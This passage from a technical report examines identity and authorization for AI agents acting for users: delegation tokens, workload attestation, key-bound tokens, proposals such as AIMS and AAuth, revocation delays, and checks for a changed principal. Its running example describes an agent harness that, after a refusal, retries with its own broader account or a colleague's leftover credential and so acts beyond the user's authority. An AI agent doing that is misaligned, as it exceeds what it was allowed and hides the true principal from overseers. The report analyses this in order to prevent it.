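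Jones and colleagues note that when a party acts on its own behalf, there is no delegation or impersonation. So the token for the exchange rates would have "expense-agent" as its subject and no "act" field. The token for Alice's claims has Alice as the subject and the agent inside "act". Each token is clear on its own, but no field connects them to a plan such as "use Alice's authority for claims and the department's for exchange rates". The harness has to hold both tokens and choose between them for every call.

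The choice needs the most care after a refusal. At 00:20 the service refuses to let the agent look up a manager's cost code with Alice's token. If the agent's own account can read all cost codes, a harness that retries with that account gets the code, but the principal for that call is the finance department instead of Alice. The department may have intended the agent to look up codes for anybody. If it didn't, Alice now has information she isn't permitted to see, and the log records only a permitted request by the agent.

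So a harness should decide in advance which of the two tokens to use, based on the purpose of the call, and never switch to one because the other failed. The tool definitions are a natural place to set this. For example, "get_exchange_rates" always uses the agent's account and "submit_claim" always uses the user's. The model then can't switch authority by rephrasing a request.

### An agent in a shared channel

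The case is harder when several people address an agent in one conversation. Alice, her colleague and their manager share a chat channel with the expense agent. Alice and her colleague can each read and file their own claims, and the manager can read and approve both sets of claims. All three can read the expenses policy. The agent's own account can read the policy and the exchange rates.

The agent could use the rights of whoever is speaking, only the rights that everyone in the channel shares, or its own.

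| Rule | Subject of the token | "File my taxi receipt" (Alice) | "List the team's claims" (manager) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's rights | The speaker, with the agent as actor | Works | Works, but the reply may show Alice her colleague's claims |
| Rights shared by all | No single subject fits | Refused, because the colleague can't file for Alice | Refused, because Alice can't read the colleague's claims |
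| Agent's own rights | The agent | Refused, because the agent's account can't file claims | Refused, because the agent's account can't read claims |

Using the speaker's rights keeps responsibility clear, since each action has one principal who asked for it. But the principal can change with every message, so the harness needs a separate grant from each member and has to keep the grants apart. The reply is the weak point, because the agent reads with the manager's authority and then writes to a room that includes people without it. Even if the agent answers the manager privately, the claims may stay in the model's context and appear in its answer to Alice's next question.

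Limiting the agent to the intersection of everyone's rights removes that leak, because the agent then reads only what every member can read. But it also excludes nearly everything useful. In this channel, only the expenses policy remains, and each new member can shrink the intersection further. The intersection also limits the agent's authority without supplying any. To read the policy, the agent still has to present somebody's token, and a token with one subject can't express "on behalf of all three".

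An agent with its own account has a stable principal, the organisation that runs it, and holds no one else's credentials that it could mix up. This works well for material that everyone in the channel may see, but the danger grows with the account's permissions. If an administrator lets the agent read all claims so that it can serve the manager, Alice can get the same list by asking the agent. The service also can't identify who asked unless the harness records the speaker separately.

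A sensible arrangement uses different rules for acting and for replying. The agent should use the speaker's authority to file or approve a claim. In the channel, it should post only what all members may read, and send anything else to the speaker in a private conversation with its own context. It can answer general questions using its own account, as long as that account has narrow access. This arrangement requires more logins and more separate contexts, and a small team that trusts its members may reasonably decide that an agent account with narrow access is enough.

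The current token fields are enough for the separate calls but can't describe the whole arrangement. McGuinness's draft defines one linear chain of actors for each token, starting from one subject. According to the IETF's minutes of the June meeting, Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable form of delegation than "sub" and an actor's "sub" provide, and that simple cases should stay simple.

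Even a token that names both the user and the agent would leave some decisions to the agent. Suppose Alice writes "file the taxi receipt for 40 euros" and her colleague adds "make it 60". A claim for 60 euros would go out under Alice's authority, but the amount would have come from someone who has no right to file for her. The harness can stop the colleague from posing as Alice by taking each speaker's identity from the chat platform's login rather than from message text. The agent still has to recognise that the correction isn't Alice's and check with her before filing the claim.

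## Agent identity standards and what attestation proves

A token can list the expense agent as its actor even when another program sends it. To show that a request is its own, the agent needs an identity that others can check and a key that only it can use. Companies already give both to ordinary server programs, and most proposals for agents build on those methods. These methods establish which software is running, but a service handling Alice's expense claims needs to know more than that.

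### How running software gets an identity

A workload is a running program, and a workload identity is a name for it that others can verify without a stored password. In SPIFFE, a widely deployed scheme, the name consists of an organisation's domain and a path such as "expense-agent".

Suppose Alice's employer manages her laptop and has installed SPIRE, the open-source implementation of SPIFFE. The agent then gets its identity in four steps:

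1. The laptop proves to the employer's SPIRE server which machine it is, for example with a key in its security chip.
2. The harness asks the SPIRE program on the laptop for an identity. That program asks the operating system which process is calling. It can read the user account the process runs under, the path of its program file and a hash of the file.
3. If these details match an entry that an administrator registered for the expense agent, the server issues a certificate that ties the agent's name to a public key. By default, the certificate lasts one hour.
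4. The harness uses the matching private key to sign requests or set up connections. A service checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the employer's signing authority.

Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running, and where, issued by a party the verifier trusts. How much it proves depends on what the platform measured. Many harnesses are scripts, and a hash of the program file covers only the interpreter that runs the script, so two different scripts can have the same hash. The hash also leaves out the instructions Alice typed and the model, which usually runs on its maker's servers.

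A company can require more evidence before it issues the certificate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware-backed evidence, the origin of the software and its configuration among the signals the company could use. The company can also repeat the checks at every renewal, so a short certificate lifetime limits how long a program can keep its identity after someone tampers with it, as well as how long a thief can use a stolen certificate.

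### Tokens that work only with a key

The certificate identifies the harness, but Alice's permission still arrives in an OAuth token. Sender-constrained tokens link the two, and OAuth has two standard ways to create them.

One is mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate as well as the server, whereas only the server does on an ordinary encrypted web connection. The authorization server puts a hash of the harness's certificate into Alice's access token, and the expenses service accepts the token only on a connection that uses that certificate. This works well inside one company's network. But proxies and load balancers often end the encrypted connection and open another one to the service behind them, and Kasselman and colleagues warn that the client's identity can get lost there.

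The other method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), protects individual requests. The harness generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the access token. With every request, the harness signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce new statements. If the thief also copies a statement, they can at most send requests with the same method and address for a short time, and a server that remembers the unique numbers can refuse those requests.

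Both methods tie Alice's token to a key that is not itself tied to Alice. If her colleague logs in through the same harness, the harness may well use the same key for both tokens. If it then sent the colleague's token instead of Alice's, the signature would still be correct and the service would accept it.

Key binding does make the 02:00 fallback fail in a narrower case, when the colleague's test credential came from a different program and the harness can't reach that program's key. If the key is in the same folder as the token, the fallback still works.

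### What a key would have changed at Salesloft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to each company's records in Salesforce, a customer database service. Google's threat researchers reported in August 2025 that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attackers searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

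Mandiant, the security company that investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there, according to Mandiant.

Whether DPoP or mutual TLS would have stopped them depends on where Drift would have kept the private key:

| Where the key is | What the attackers could have done |
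|---|---|
| In a file or secret store beside the tokens | Take both and work from their own machines |
| In a signing service that never releases the key, but that they could call from inside Drift's environment | Use the tokens only while they still had that access |
| In a signing service they could not call | Nothing with the tokens alone |

So a key would have helped most if Drift had stored it more carefully than the tokens. It would have helped even in the second case, because the attackers would have had to stay inside Drift's systems throughout the export, where Salesloft was more likely to see them and could have shut them out.

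A key wouldn't have prevented a mix-up between Drift's customers, because one Drift key could have served all of them. If Drift had looked up one company's records with another company's token, the signature would still have been valid. The theft is good evidence that key binding protects against thieves, but not that it stops legitimate software from using the wrong account.

### AIMS, a plan for using existing standards

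The document by Kasselman and colleagues is usually called AIMS, after the Agent Identity Management System it describes. Its authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. AIMS treats an agent as a workload and arranges existing standards in layers rather than defining a new protocol. The layers start with an identifier and a credential, then add login, authorization and monitoring.

Under AIMS, Alice's agent has exactly one workload identifier. When Alice approves access in her browser, the harness redeems the authorization code using its workload credential in place of a fixed client secret. The access token then names Alice in the "sub" field and the agent in the "client_id" field, so an ordinary token identifies both without an "act" field.

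McGuinness's actor profile forbids using the client identifier this way. AIMS avoids the ambiguity of a shared identifier by giving each agent its own, but a service would still look for the agent's identifier in different places under the two drafts. Developers who combine the drafts will have to choose one place.

AIMS also requires audit logs to record the agent's identifier, any user it acts for, the action and the authorization decision. If the agent switched to the colleague's account at 02:00, the log would show the same agent with a different user from then on. The next morning, someone could use the log to work out which claims to reverse, but nothing in AIMS would have stopped the agent from filing them.

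By September 2026, WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, had adopted AIMS, and a working group version had replaced the individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document. AIMS isn't yet a standard, and the group can still change it.

### Hardt's AAuth

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) instead proposes a new protocol that gives every running copy of an agent its own identifier and signing key. The agent signs every request it sends, and the protocol has no bearer tokens.

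An agent provider issues the agent's identity. The person the agent acts for chooses a separate "person server", which identifies that person to services. Hardt defines a person as a user or organisation accountable for the agent, which is close to the meaning of "principal" here.

To file a claim, Alice's harness first asks her person server for a person token. This token identifies Alice to the expenses service, works only with the agent's key and lasts at most an hour. Some services may accept this token alone. If the expenses service requires consent for specific access, it signs a description of that access, which the harness sends to the person server. Once Alice approves, the harness receives a second token covering it.

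The person server must associate each agent with exactly one person and must not let anyone else claim the agent afterwards. To change an agent's principal, for example when an employee leaves, the server must revoke the old association and create a new one. Hardt argues that this prevents one person from using another's consent through the same agent.

The one-person rule has an exception for intermediaries. An MCP server that receives requests from many agents acts for each person whose token it presents to another service. If such a server retrieved the wrong token from a cache, as HashiCorp's Terraform server did, the rule wouldn't prevent the mix-up.

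Hardt also includes an optional "account" field, which MCP lacks. If Alice has connected two accounts at one service, the harness can specify which one to use. The service then writes that choice into the token request, the resulting token also contains it, and the service enforces it. If the harness omits the field, the service's default applies.

Hardt's draft reached version 11 on 25 September 2026. It was still an individual IETF submission that no working group had adopted. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that the draft has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

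### The other AAuth and OIDC-A

Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White independently chose the name AAuth for a proposal that extends OAuth. They first described it in 2025 for agents that people reach by phone or text message, channels that have no browser to show a consent screen. The agent asks the person for identifying details in conversation and sends them to the authorization server to get a token.

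This can reach the wrong person in a way the earlier cases could not. If the model mishears a date of birth or invents a missing digit, the details may match somebody else. Preventing this is a main aim of Rosenberg and White's design. Attestation can't prevent such mistakes, because a genuine, unmodified agent can make them.

OIDC-A (OpenID Connect for Agents) is a 2025 individual proposal by Subramanya Nagabhushanaradhya, not an OpenID Foundation specification. It adds fields to the OpenID Connect login token for the agent's model, provider and running instance, the user who delegated the work, and attestation evidence. Of these schemes, it is the most explicit about putting the attestation evidence and the user's name in one token.

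### Old standards or a new protocol

Lombardo, who co-wrote AIMS, argues in *Assembly Required* for using existing standards: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Lombardo accepts that agents are riskier than ordinary server programs, since they choose their tools as they go and often cross between organisations. But they still need identifiers, credentials and permissions, and the industry has spent two decades building and testing tools for these. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let programs log in with workload credentials instead of fixed API keys. Where something is missing, such as a way to approve one operation in the middle of a task, Lombardo favours a small extension.

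Hardt replies that OAuth's basic assumptions don't fit agents. OAuth was designed for programs whose developers know in advance which services to use and can register with each one, but an agent discovers services while it works. The agent also has no identity it can carry between services, because its client identifier has meaning only at the server that issued it. Hardt's example is MCP, which adopted OAuth and soon needed automatic registration. Even then, an agent had a different identifier at each server. Hardt thinks changing OAuth enough to fix these problems would break existing systems and make the protocol unrecognisable.

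Some of Hardt's objections are weaker than they appear. OAuth tokens don't have to be bearer tokens, and his own draft recommends DPoP for existing OAuth systems. A harness that identifies itself by a web address also already has a portable name. The one-person rule is harder to get from the existing standards, because AIMS doesn't require any party to keep a lasting record of which agent belongs to whom. But an authorization server could adopt the rule under OAuth by refusing to issue tokens for more than one user to the same agent identifier.

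The main practical difference between OAuth and AAuth is adoption. MCP already uses OAuth, while services would have to add support for AAuth. Hardt accounts for this by letting a service keep its existing login and wrap its OAuth token so that the token works only with the agent's signature. But the service's own login page then decides which account the agent gets, which brings back the risk that the browser is signed in to the wrong one.

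The OAuth working group hasn't settled the argument either. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of September meetings in which the group examined whether its long-standing assumptions still hold for agents that work with little human involvement.

### NIST's position

In an August 2026 post, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that many of the identity problems with agents are the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. It advised developers to build on established standards and practices rather than neglect them in a rush to deploy.

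NIST's project is at an early stage. In February, NIST proposed to demonstrate how companies can apply identity standards to agents, and asked for comments by 2 April (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). The paper's questions include how a company might identify its agents and what information about an agent is essential. In October, NIST published a second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The February paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a later announcement of a 10 November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

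The project's scope fits Alice's case fairly well. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE among the standards under consideration. It says the project doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The project would therefore cover an agent that Alice's employer runs, but not an unknown vendor's agent that contacts the expenses service.

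### A refresh, a switch and a move

These schemes respond differently to the events of Alice's night. In the table, the 02:00 switch is to her colleague's credential on the same laptop, and the last column covers the employer moving the agent to another machine.

| Scheme | Refresh at 23:00 | Switch at 02:00 | Move to another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation alone | Not involved; the agent's certificate renews separately | Everything stays valid | The new machine needs its own checks; the agent's name can stay the same |
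| DPoP or mutual TLS | The harness proves it has the key | Works if the harness has the key for the colleague's token | Fails unless the key moves or the server issues new tokens |
| AIMS | New token names Alice and the agent | Token names the colleague and the same agent | New credential, possibly under the same agent name |
| Hardt's AAuth | Person server finds Alice from the agent's identifier | Refused, unless the harness also loads a different agent's identity and key | A new copy may need Alice's approval |
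| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Follows OAuth | Follows OAuth; wrong personal details are a further risk | Follows OAuth |
| OIDC-A | A new login token, if issued, names Alice and the agent | Login token names the colleague as delegator; the software details stay the same | New details for the running copy |

With mutual TLS, routine certificate replacement can interrupt an overnight run. The access token contains the hash of one certificate, and SPIRE replaces the harness's certificate at least once an hour. Once the harness starts using the new certificate, the service refuses the old token, although Alice's permission hasn't changed. The harness should then get a new access token for her. If it instead treats the refusal as a failed login and tries the next credential on the machine, it changes the principal it acts for.

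Under Hardt's AAuth, whether the harness can switch to the colleague's account depends on what the colleague left behind. If the harness asks Alice's person server to connect her agent to the colleague, the server must refuse. But a leftover test setup might include a whole agent identity, with its own key and its own association with the colleague. If the harness loads all of it, servers can't distinguish the harness from the colleague's agent, and Alice's claims go out under the colleague's authority without breaking the one-person rule.

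What happens when an agent moves to another machine depends on where its key is stored. If the key is in a file and someone copies the laptop's whole disk, the agent can keep working on the new machine, and services may not detect the change. If the key is in the old laptop's security chip, the copied tokens won't work on the new machine. This protects Alice from a thief, but a legitimate move may then require a new login, and the browser on the new machine may be signed in to another account. Hardt's draft usefully adds that the person server should treat an agent it hasn't seen before as a new enrolment and show this clearly on Alice's consent screen.

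### Valid evidence for the wrong person

When the harness falls back to the colleague's credential at 02:00, only the subject of the OAuth token changes, and SPIRE doesn't check that. The same program file, with the same hash, keeps running on the same machine under the same operating system account. Its certificate remains valid, and the next renewal succeeds because the process still matches what the administrator registered. Ordinary workload attestation therefore shows which software is acting but not on whose behalf, and it can remain valid after a switch between two accounts.

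Attestation can also change while the principal stays the same. If the harness updates itself at midnight, its program file gets a new hash, and SPIRE may refuse to renew the harness's identity until an administrator registers the new version, even though Alice is still the principal. A program that treated changes in attestation as changes of principal would raise a false alarm at midnight and miss the switch at 02:00.

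A company can narrow the gap by measuring something specific to a user. SPIRE can read the operating system account, so if Alice and her colleague have separate accounts on the laptop, their agents can have separate identities. On a shared server, the employer could run one container per employee and name Alice's "expense-agent/alice". The colleague's token could still end up in Alice's container, but the service could compare the name in the certificate with the name in the token and refuse the request if they don't match. Somebody has to write that rule, since neither the certificate nor the token enforces it alone.

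Even this doesn't separate Alice's work account from her personal one, because both belong to the same person and may run under the same operating system account. A comparison of names would also need to include which organisation's authority the task uses.

The AIMS and OIDC-A proposals name both the user and the agent in the same token, and token exchange with an actor field can do the same. But each new token can pair the agent with a different user. In Hardt's AAuth, the person server also stores the pair and must reject a different user for that agent. DPoP, mutual TLS and workload identity don't tie an agent to a user.

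In the modes of Hardt's design that rely on a person server, the expenses service's logs can't name the agent that made a request. The service can identify Alice and the key that signed the request, but it doesn't receive the agent's name. Earlier versions of the draft recorded the chain of agents in an "act" field. Hardt removed it, arguing that a service can't evaluate agents it has no relationship with and doesn't need to see Alice's tools. The person server keeps that history, so to find out which agent filed a claim, the employer would have to request it from there or match the key to an agent some other way.

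### What agent identities reveal about people

That choice partly answers a privacy objection that Flanagan (2026) develops at length in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*. People use agents to look for housing, manage medical conditions or find a new job without telling their employer. If services can link an agent's activities to each other and to a person, they can learn more than they would from web browsing. A visit to an airline's website shows an interest in flights, but an agent's request might also reveal a medical condition, a budget and an interview the next morning.

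Flanagan accepts that identification can help decide who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions, but she argues that different purposes require different information. A service may need proof that an agent has authority to do something without needing to know who granted it.

Hardt's main reply is to give Alice a different identifier at each service, so that an airline and a job site can't match her by name. The person token also replaces the agent's own identifier, which would otherwise act as a pseudonym for Alice across services because each agent belongs to one person.

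Hardt acknowledges that the protection is incomplete. The agent signs with the same key at every service, so services that compare keys can still link its visits. An optional field naming Alice's organisation is also kept the same everywhere so that services can recognise a customer or block an abusive company. The person server can see every service for which it issues her agent a token. This is easier to accept than tracking by strangers because Alice can choose who runs that server, but an employee may have to use their employer's server.

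Kasselman and colleagues would put less information in each token. They recommend short-lived tokens for a single service and, where possible, opaque tokens that a service has to check with the authorization server. Opaque tokens keep Alice's details out of logs and away from intermediaries, but they reveal to the authorization server when services check them. AIMS also requires stable identifiers and lasting audit records, so a company still has to decide who may read those records and how long to keep them.

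The objection is most persuasive against a single identifier that follows a person or an agent across unrelated services, but detecting a change of principal doesn't require one. The harness can keep its own list of Alice's issuer and subject at each service, even if every subject is a different random string. When the colleague's token arrives at 02:00, its subject won't match the one stored for the expenses service. The harness can detect this mismatch without sharing anything about Alice with the airline or the job site.

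## When authority has ended but the token still works

At 02:00 the harness renews Alice's access token, which then lasts until 03:00. If her employer's personnel system records at 02:05 that she has left the company, her authority ends, but the token still names her. A token can also outlast her authority if she moves to another department and may no longer charge costs to the old one, or if she withdraws the agent's access herself. The agent is due to run until 06:00, and the number of claims it files without authority depends on how the change reaches the expenses service.

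### Expiry, introspection and events

The slowest way to detect that authority has ended is to wait for the token to expire. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, call an access token self-contained if it holds everything a service needs to decide whether to allow a request. If Alice's one-hour token, issued at 02:00, is self-contained and the server revokes her access at 02:05, the token works for another 55 minutes. At 03:00 the harness tries to refresh it and the server refuses.

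Shorter token lifetimes reduce how long the agent can keep acting after its authority ends. Five-minute tokens would limit this to five minutes, but the harness would need 96 tokens between 22:00 and 06:00 instead of eight. Each extra renewal is another chance for a race condition between processes or a fallback to the wrong credential.

The service can also ask the authorization server about the token each time it receives one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this process, called introspection. The service sends the token and gets back an "active" field that is either true or false. For an active token, the reply can also include the subject, issuer, permissions and expiry time. For an inactive token, the server should not include any other information, including why the token is inactive.

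Checking the token on every request would stop the agent at its first claim after the 02:05 revocation, but it adds a network call to each claim. Richer therefore lets services cache the result, though not past the token's expiry. If the expenses service caches results for five minutes, it can accept claims for at most five minutes after a revocation. If it last checked at 02:04, it accepts the agent's claims until 02:09, four minutes after the token was revoked.

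The third way is for the authorization server to notify the service. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), usually called CAEP, defines the events. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the foundation has approved both as final specifications.

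If Alice leaves, the server can send a "session-revoked" event. If she changes department, the fitting event is "token-claims-change", which identifies a token and gives the new values of its fields. Shortened and with simplified names, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "expenses-service",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "jwt_id",
    "iss": "employer-login",
    "jti": "token-from-0200"
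  },
  "events": {
    "token-claims-change": {
      "claims": { "department": "sales" }
    }
  }
}
```

The "jti" field identifies one token. If the harness has already exchanged that token for another, the second token has its own identifier, which the event doesn't include. A "session-revoked" event can also fail to cover the agent. If the event specifies a combination of user, device and organisation, it applies only to sessions that match all of them. An event about Alice on her laptop wouldn't cover an agent that runs for her on a server.

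None of CAEP's eight event types is specifically for withdrawn consent, so a server would have to report it as a revoked session. Support for role changes may also be patchy, because the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not for changed token fields.

| How the service finds out | When it stops accepting claims | Delay after 02:05 |
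|---|---|---|
| Token expires | 03:00 | 55 minutes |
| Introspection with a five-minute cache | 02:10 at the latest | At most 5 minutes |
| Introspection on every request | At the next claim | None |
| Event | When the event arrives and the service acts on it | Usually short, but with no guaranteed limit |

In CAEP's sample messages, the server issues the event 168 seconds after the change it reports. These values are illustrative, but they show that an event isn't necessarily faster than a cached answer.

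All these delays start when the authorization server learns of the change, which may be after it happens. Introspection relies on the server's records. Richer explains that "active" generally means that the server issued the token, the resource owner hasn't revoked it and it hasn't expired. If the personnel system moves Alice to another department and nobody tells the authorization server, introspection still returns "true". The expenses service therefore also needs to check her current rights in its own records.

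### Refresh tokens that survive a password change

Someone who suspects misuse of their account usually changes the password. This may not stop an agent, because the harness doesn't use the password after the first login. Whether the refresh token survives depends on the authorization server's rules, which can be intricate. Microsoft publishes the rules for Entra, its login service for organisations, where most refresh tokens last 90 days by default. The rules differ mainly between public and confidential clients. A confidential client is one that can keep a secret, as a hosted agent usually can.

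| Event | Public client, password login | Public client, login without a password | Confidential client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice changes her password | Revoked | Still works | Still works |
| Administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Revoked | Still works | Still works |
| Administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |
| Alice signs out everywhere (single sign-out) | Still works | Still works | Still works |
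| Alice or an administrator revokes her refresh tokens | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |

Whether a password reset stops a hosted agent depends on which administration page the administrator used. Explicitly revoking the refresh tokens is the dependable choice. Entra doesn't invalidate an old refresh token when a client uses it, so a forgotten copy on disk may still work even after the harness has replaced it.

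Microsoft tells administrators to disable a departing employee's account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the person's devices. After that, Entra issues no new tokens for the account, but existing access tokens normally work until they expire, by default after an hour.

Access is harder to cut off at outside services. Suppose the expenses service has its own authorization server, which used the employer's login only once, at 22:00, to identify Alice. The expenses service issued the refresh token, so the employer can't revoke it. Unless the service checks with the employer again or is notified that Alice's account has closed, it can keep renewing her access. Microsoft describes the same problem with browser sessions, where an application that has issued its own session token might never send the user back to Entra while that token is valid. Automated provisioning helps by copying account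 changes to outside applications, but Entra typically runs it only every 20 to 40 minutes.

The harness can reduce the risk by revoking its own tokens when the job is done. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client does this by sending the token to a revocation address at the authorization server. Servers that offer revocation must support it for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant if it can. This is recommended but not required, so a harness that revokes its refresh token should also delete its access token.

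### Passing a revocation on to sub-agents

Suppose the expense agent exchanged Alice's token at 02:04 to get a token for the receipt reader. If the server made the new token valid for a full hour, it expires at 03:04, four minutes after Alice's token. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. It is hardest when the token format lets an agent narrow a token and pass it on without contacting a server, because the authorization server may not know that the later tokens exist.

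*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that revoking a delegation invalidate all delegations derived from it. It also recommends that delegation tokens last only seconds to minutes and that the software running agents subscribe to revocation events. The guidance lets organisations allow a grace period for operations already in progress, but favours quick revocation where the risk is high.

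Cascading revocation is easy to get wrong when agents are shared. Suppose a receipt reader works for both Alice's expense agent and the company's audit agent, and passes foreign receipts to a currency converter. Alice then withdraws her expense agent's access. If the system responds by shutting down the receipt reader and the converter, the audit stops too, even though nobody withdrew the audit agent's authority.

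Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a precise rule for this case. They represent delegations as a graph in which each edge is one agent's grant to another, and each root is a source of authority that services already trust. An agent stays authorized as long as at least one unbroken path connects it to a root. When someone withdraws an edge e from graph G, the agents that should lose their authority are

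T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from any root. In words, these are the agents whose every path to a root used the withdrawn edge. If the edge from Alice's expense agent to the receipt reader disappears, the path through the audit agent remains, so the set is empty and both the reader and the converter keep working. Without the audit agent, both would lose their authority. That includes the converter if an outside company runs it, whereas a cascade limited to the employer's own systems would miss it.

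When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the system has to calculate their effect together. Suppose the employer ends Alice's delegation and the audit's at the same moment. If the system checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, neither disconnects the reader, because the other path is still there. Combining the two results therefore revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs and found that it missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled sets.

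They also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In 320 selected withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA kept the agent authorized every time, while a cascade that revokes all descendants revoked it every time. Over 1,960 withdrawals, the cascade matched the intended result in only 35.7% of cases. VERA's perfect score means little, since its own rule defines the intended result. The cascade's errors are more informative, but the researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often real companies would have this problem. VERA also doesn't cover how revocations reach the services, where most of the delays above arise.

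VERA's rule determines whether an agent still has authority, but Alice's task also depends on whose authority it is. The receipt reader may keep working for the audit, but it must stop reading receipts on Alice's behalf. If it continued her task using the audit's grant, the principal would change. VERA's delegation records include the resource and the action, so a system can avoid this by applying the rule separately to each permission. The system can then follow both VERA and the coalition's advice by canceling every token that descends from Alice's grant and leaving the shared agent running with its other tokens.

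### Requests already sent

Even an instant revocation can't undo what the agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted, and nobody can recall information a recipient already has. If the receipt reader has stored Alice's receipts, losing access to her mailbox only stops it from reading more.

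Timeouts are the most awkward case. Suppose the agent submits a claim at 02:04, gets no reply, and loses its access at 02:05. It can't retry, but the claim may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorization it used until the service confirms what happened. In Alice's case, the agent may no longer have permission to check, so someone at the company would have to look the claim up.

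### Authority for a job that runs all night

Quick revocation works best with short-lived authority, but a long job needs authority that lasts until the job is done. If Alice's agent had only the one-hour token issued at 22:00, it would stop at 23:00 with most of the receipts unread. A refresh token with Entra's default lifetime of 90 days would let the agent finish, but it lasts 270 times as long as the eight-hour job.

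South describes an even longer task, in which an agent spends days or weeks setting up equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee. South argues that the agent needs a durable identity of its own, separate from that of the person who started the job, and acknowledges that this identity would be a valuable target for attackers.

Whether such authority should outlast the person depends on whose task the agent is doing. Setting up a new employee is the company's task and should continue if the manager who started it resigns. The company should be the principal from the start, so that the agent doesn't depend on the manager's account. Alice's expense claims depend on her own right to file them, and the agent should stop filing them when that right ends.

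For jobs like Alice's, the authorization server could end the grant at 06:00, whatever its default lifetime. South also suggests limiting the number of operations. If Alice has 40 receipts, the agent gets permission for 40 submissions. If it has 12 left when her authority ends at 02:05, it can file at most 12 unauthorized claims, even if the news takes all night to arrive. A time limit alone doesn't cap the number of claims, because an agent can file many in an hour.

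The agent can also start with little authority and ask for more as needed. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets the agent send a request to a person's phone and continue with other work while it waits. The request can include a message explaining the action. At 02:05 Alice is asleep, so her agent would probably wait until morning, but a company could send some requests to a manager on duty. The approval doesn't replace a check of the approver's current rights, since someone who has just left the company may still have the phone and tap "approve".

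### What Okta and Microsoft offer for agents

Okta, which sells login systems to companies, says in its product announcement that a "kill switch" can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strays from its task. According to Okta's support documentation, however, the switch is manual, and neither policy violations nor unusual behaviour trigger it. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them explicitly. Okta includes the switch in Okta for AI Agents but not in Agent SSO, its more basic product.

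The two descriptions are partly compatible, because an administrator can revoke tokens immediately. But a service that accepts self-contained tokens without checking whether they have been revoked will still accept them. In the case of Alice's agent, someone would also have to be awake at 02:05 to revoke the tokens.

Microsoft's controls for agents apply mainly when an agent requests a token. According to Microsoft, Entra then identifies the agent, checks the organisation's access policies and can block the request. The company says agent identities don't support some policies, including session controls and sign-in frequency. Administrators can also disable an agent's identity to stop its activity while they investigate.

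Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets administrators revoke access tokens for applications that support it. Microsoft describes the effect as "near real time" but doesn't give a figure in minutes. If the expenses service doesn't support continuous access evaluation, the agent can keep filing claims until 03:00.

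## How an agent can notice that its principal has changed

When Alice's harness falls back to the colleague's credential at 02:00, the expenses service raises no error because the credential is valid. The harness can still catch the switch before it files a claim if it has a record of whom the task is for and a way to find out whom the new credential belongs to, but plain OAuth provides neither.

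### A check in four steps

1. When Alice authorises the task at 22:00, the harness records the expected identity for each service the task will use.
2. At every credential event, the harness asks whom its current credential stands for.
3. It compares the answer with the record, field by field. The result is a match, a mismatch or, if no usable answer came back, unknown.
4. It ties the result to that one credential and sends the next request only after a match.

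For the expenses service, the record might look like this:

| Field | Expected value | What a different value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | employer-login | Another login system identified the user |
| Subject | user-1042 | Another user |
| Organisation | The employer's account number at the service | Perhaps the same person, but another organisation's authority |
| Agent | expense-agent | Another agent is using Alice's authority |

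The harness should show Alice the account and organisation that the first token opens, and save them in this record only once she confirms them. If it saved them without asking, and her browser was signed in to her personal account at 22:00, it would store that account as the expected one, and every later check would pass.

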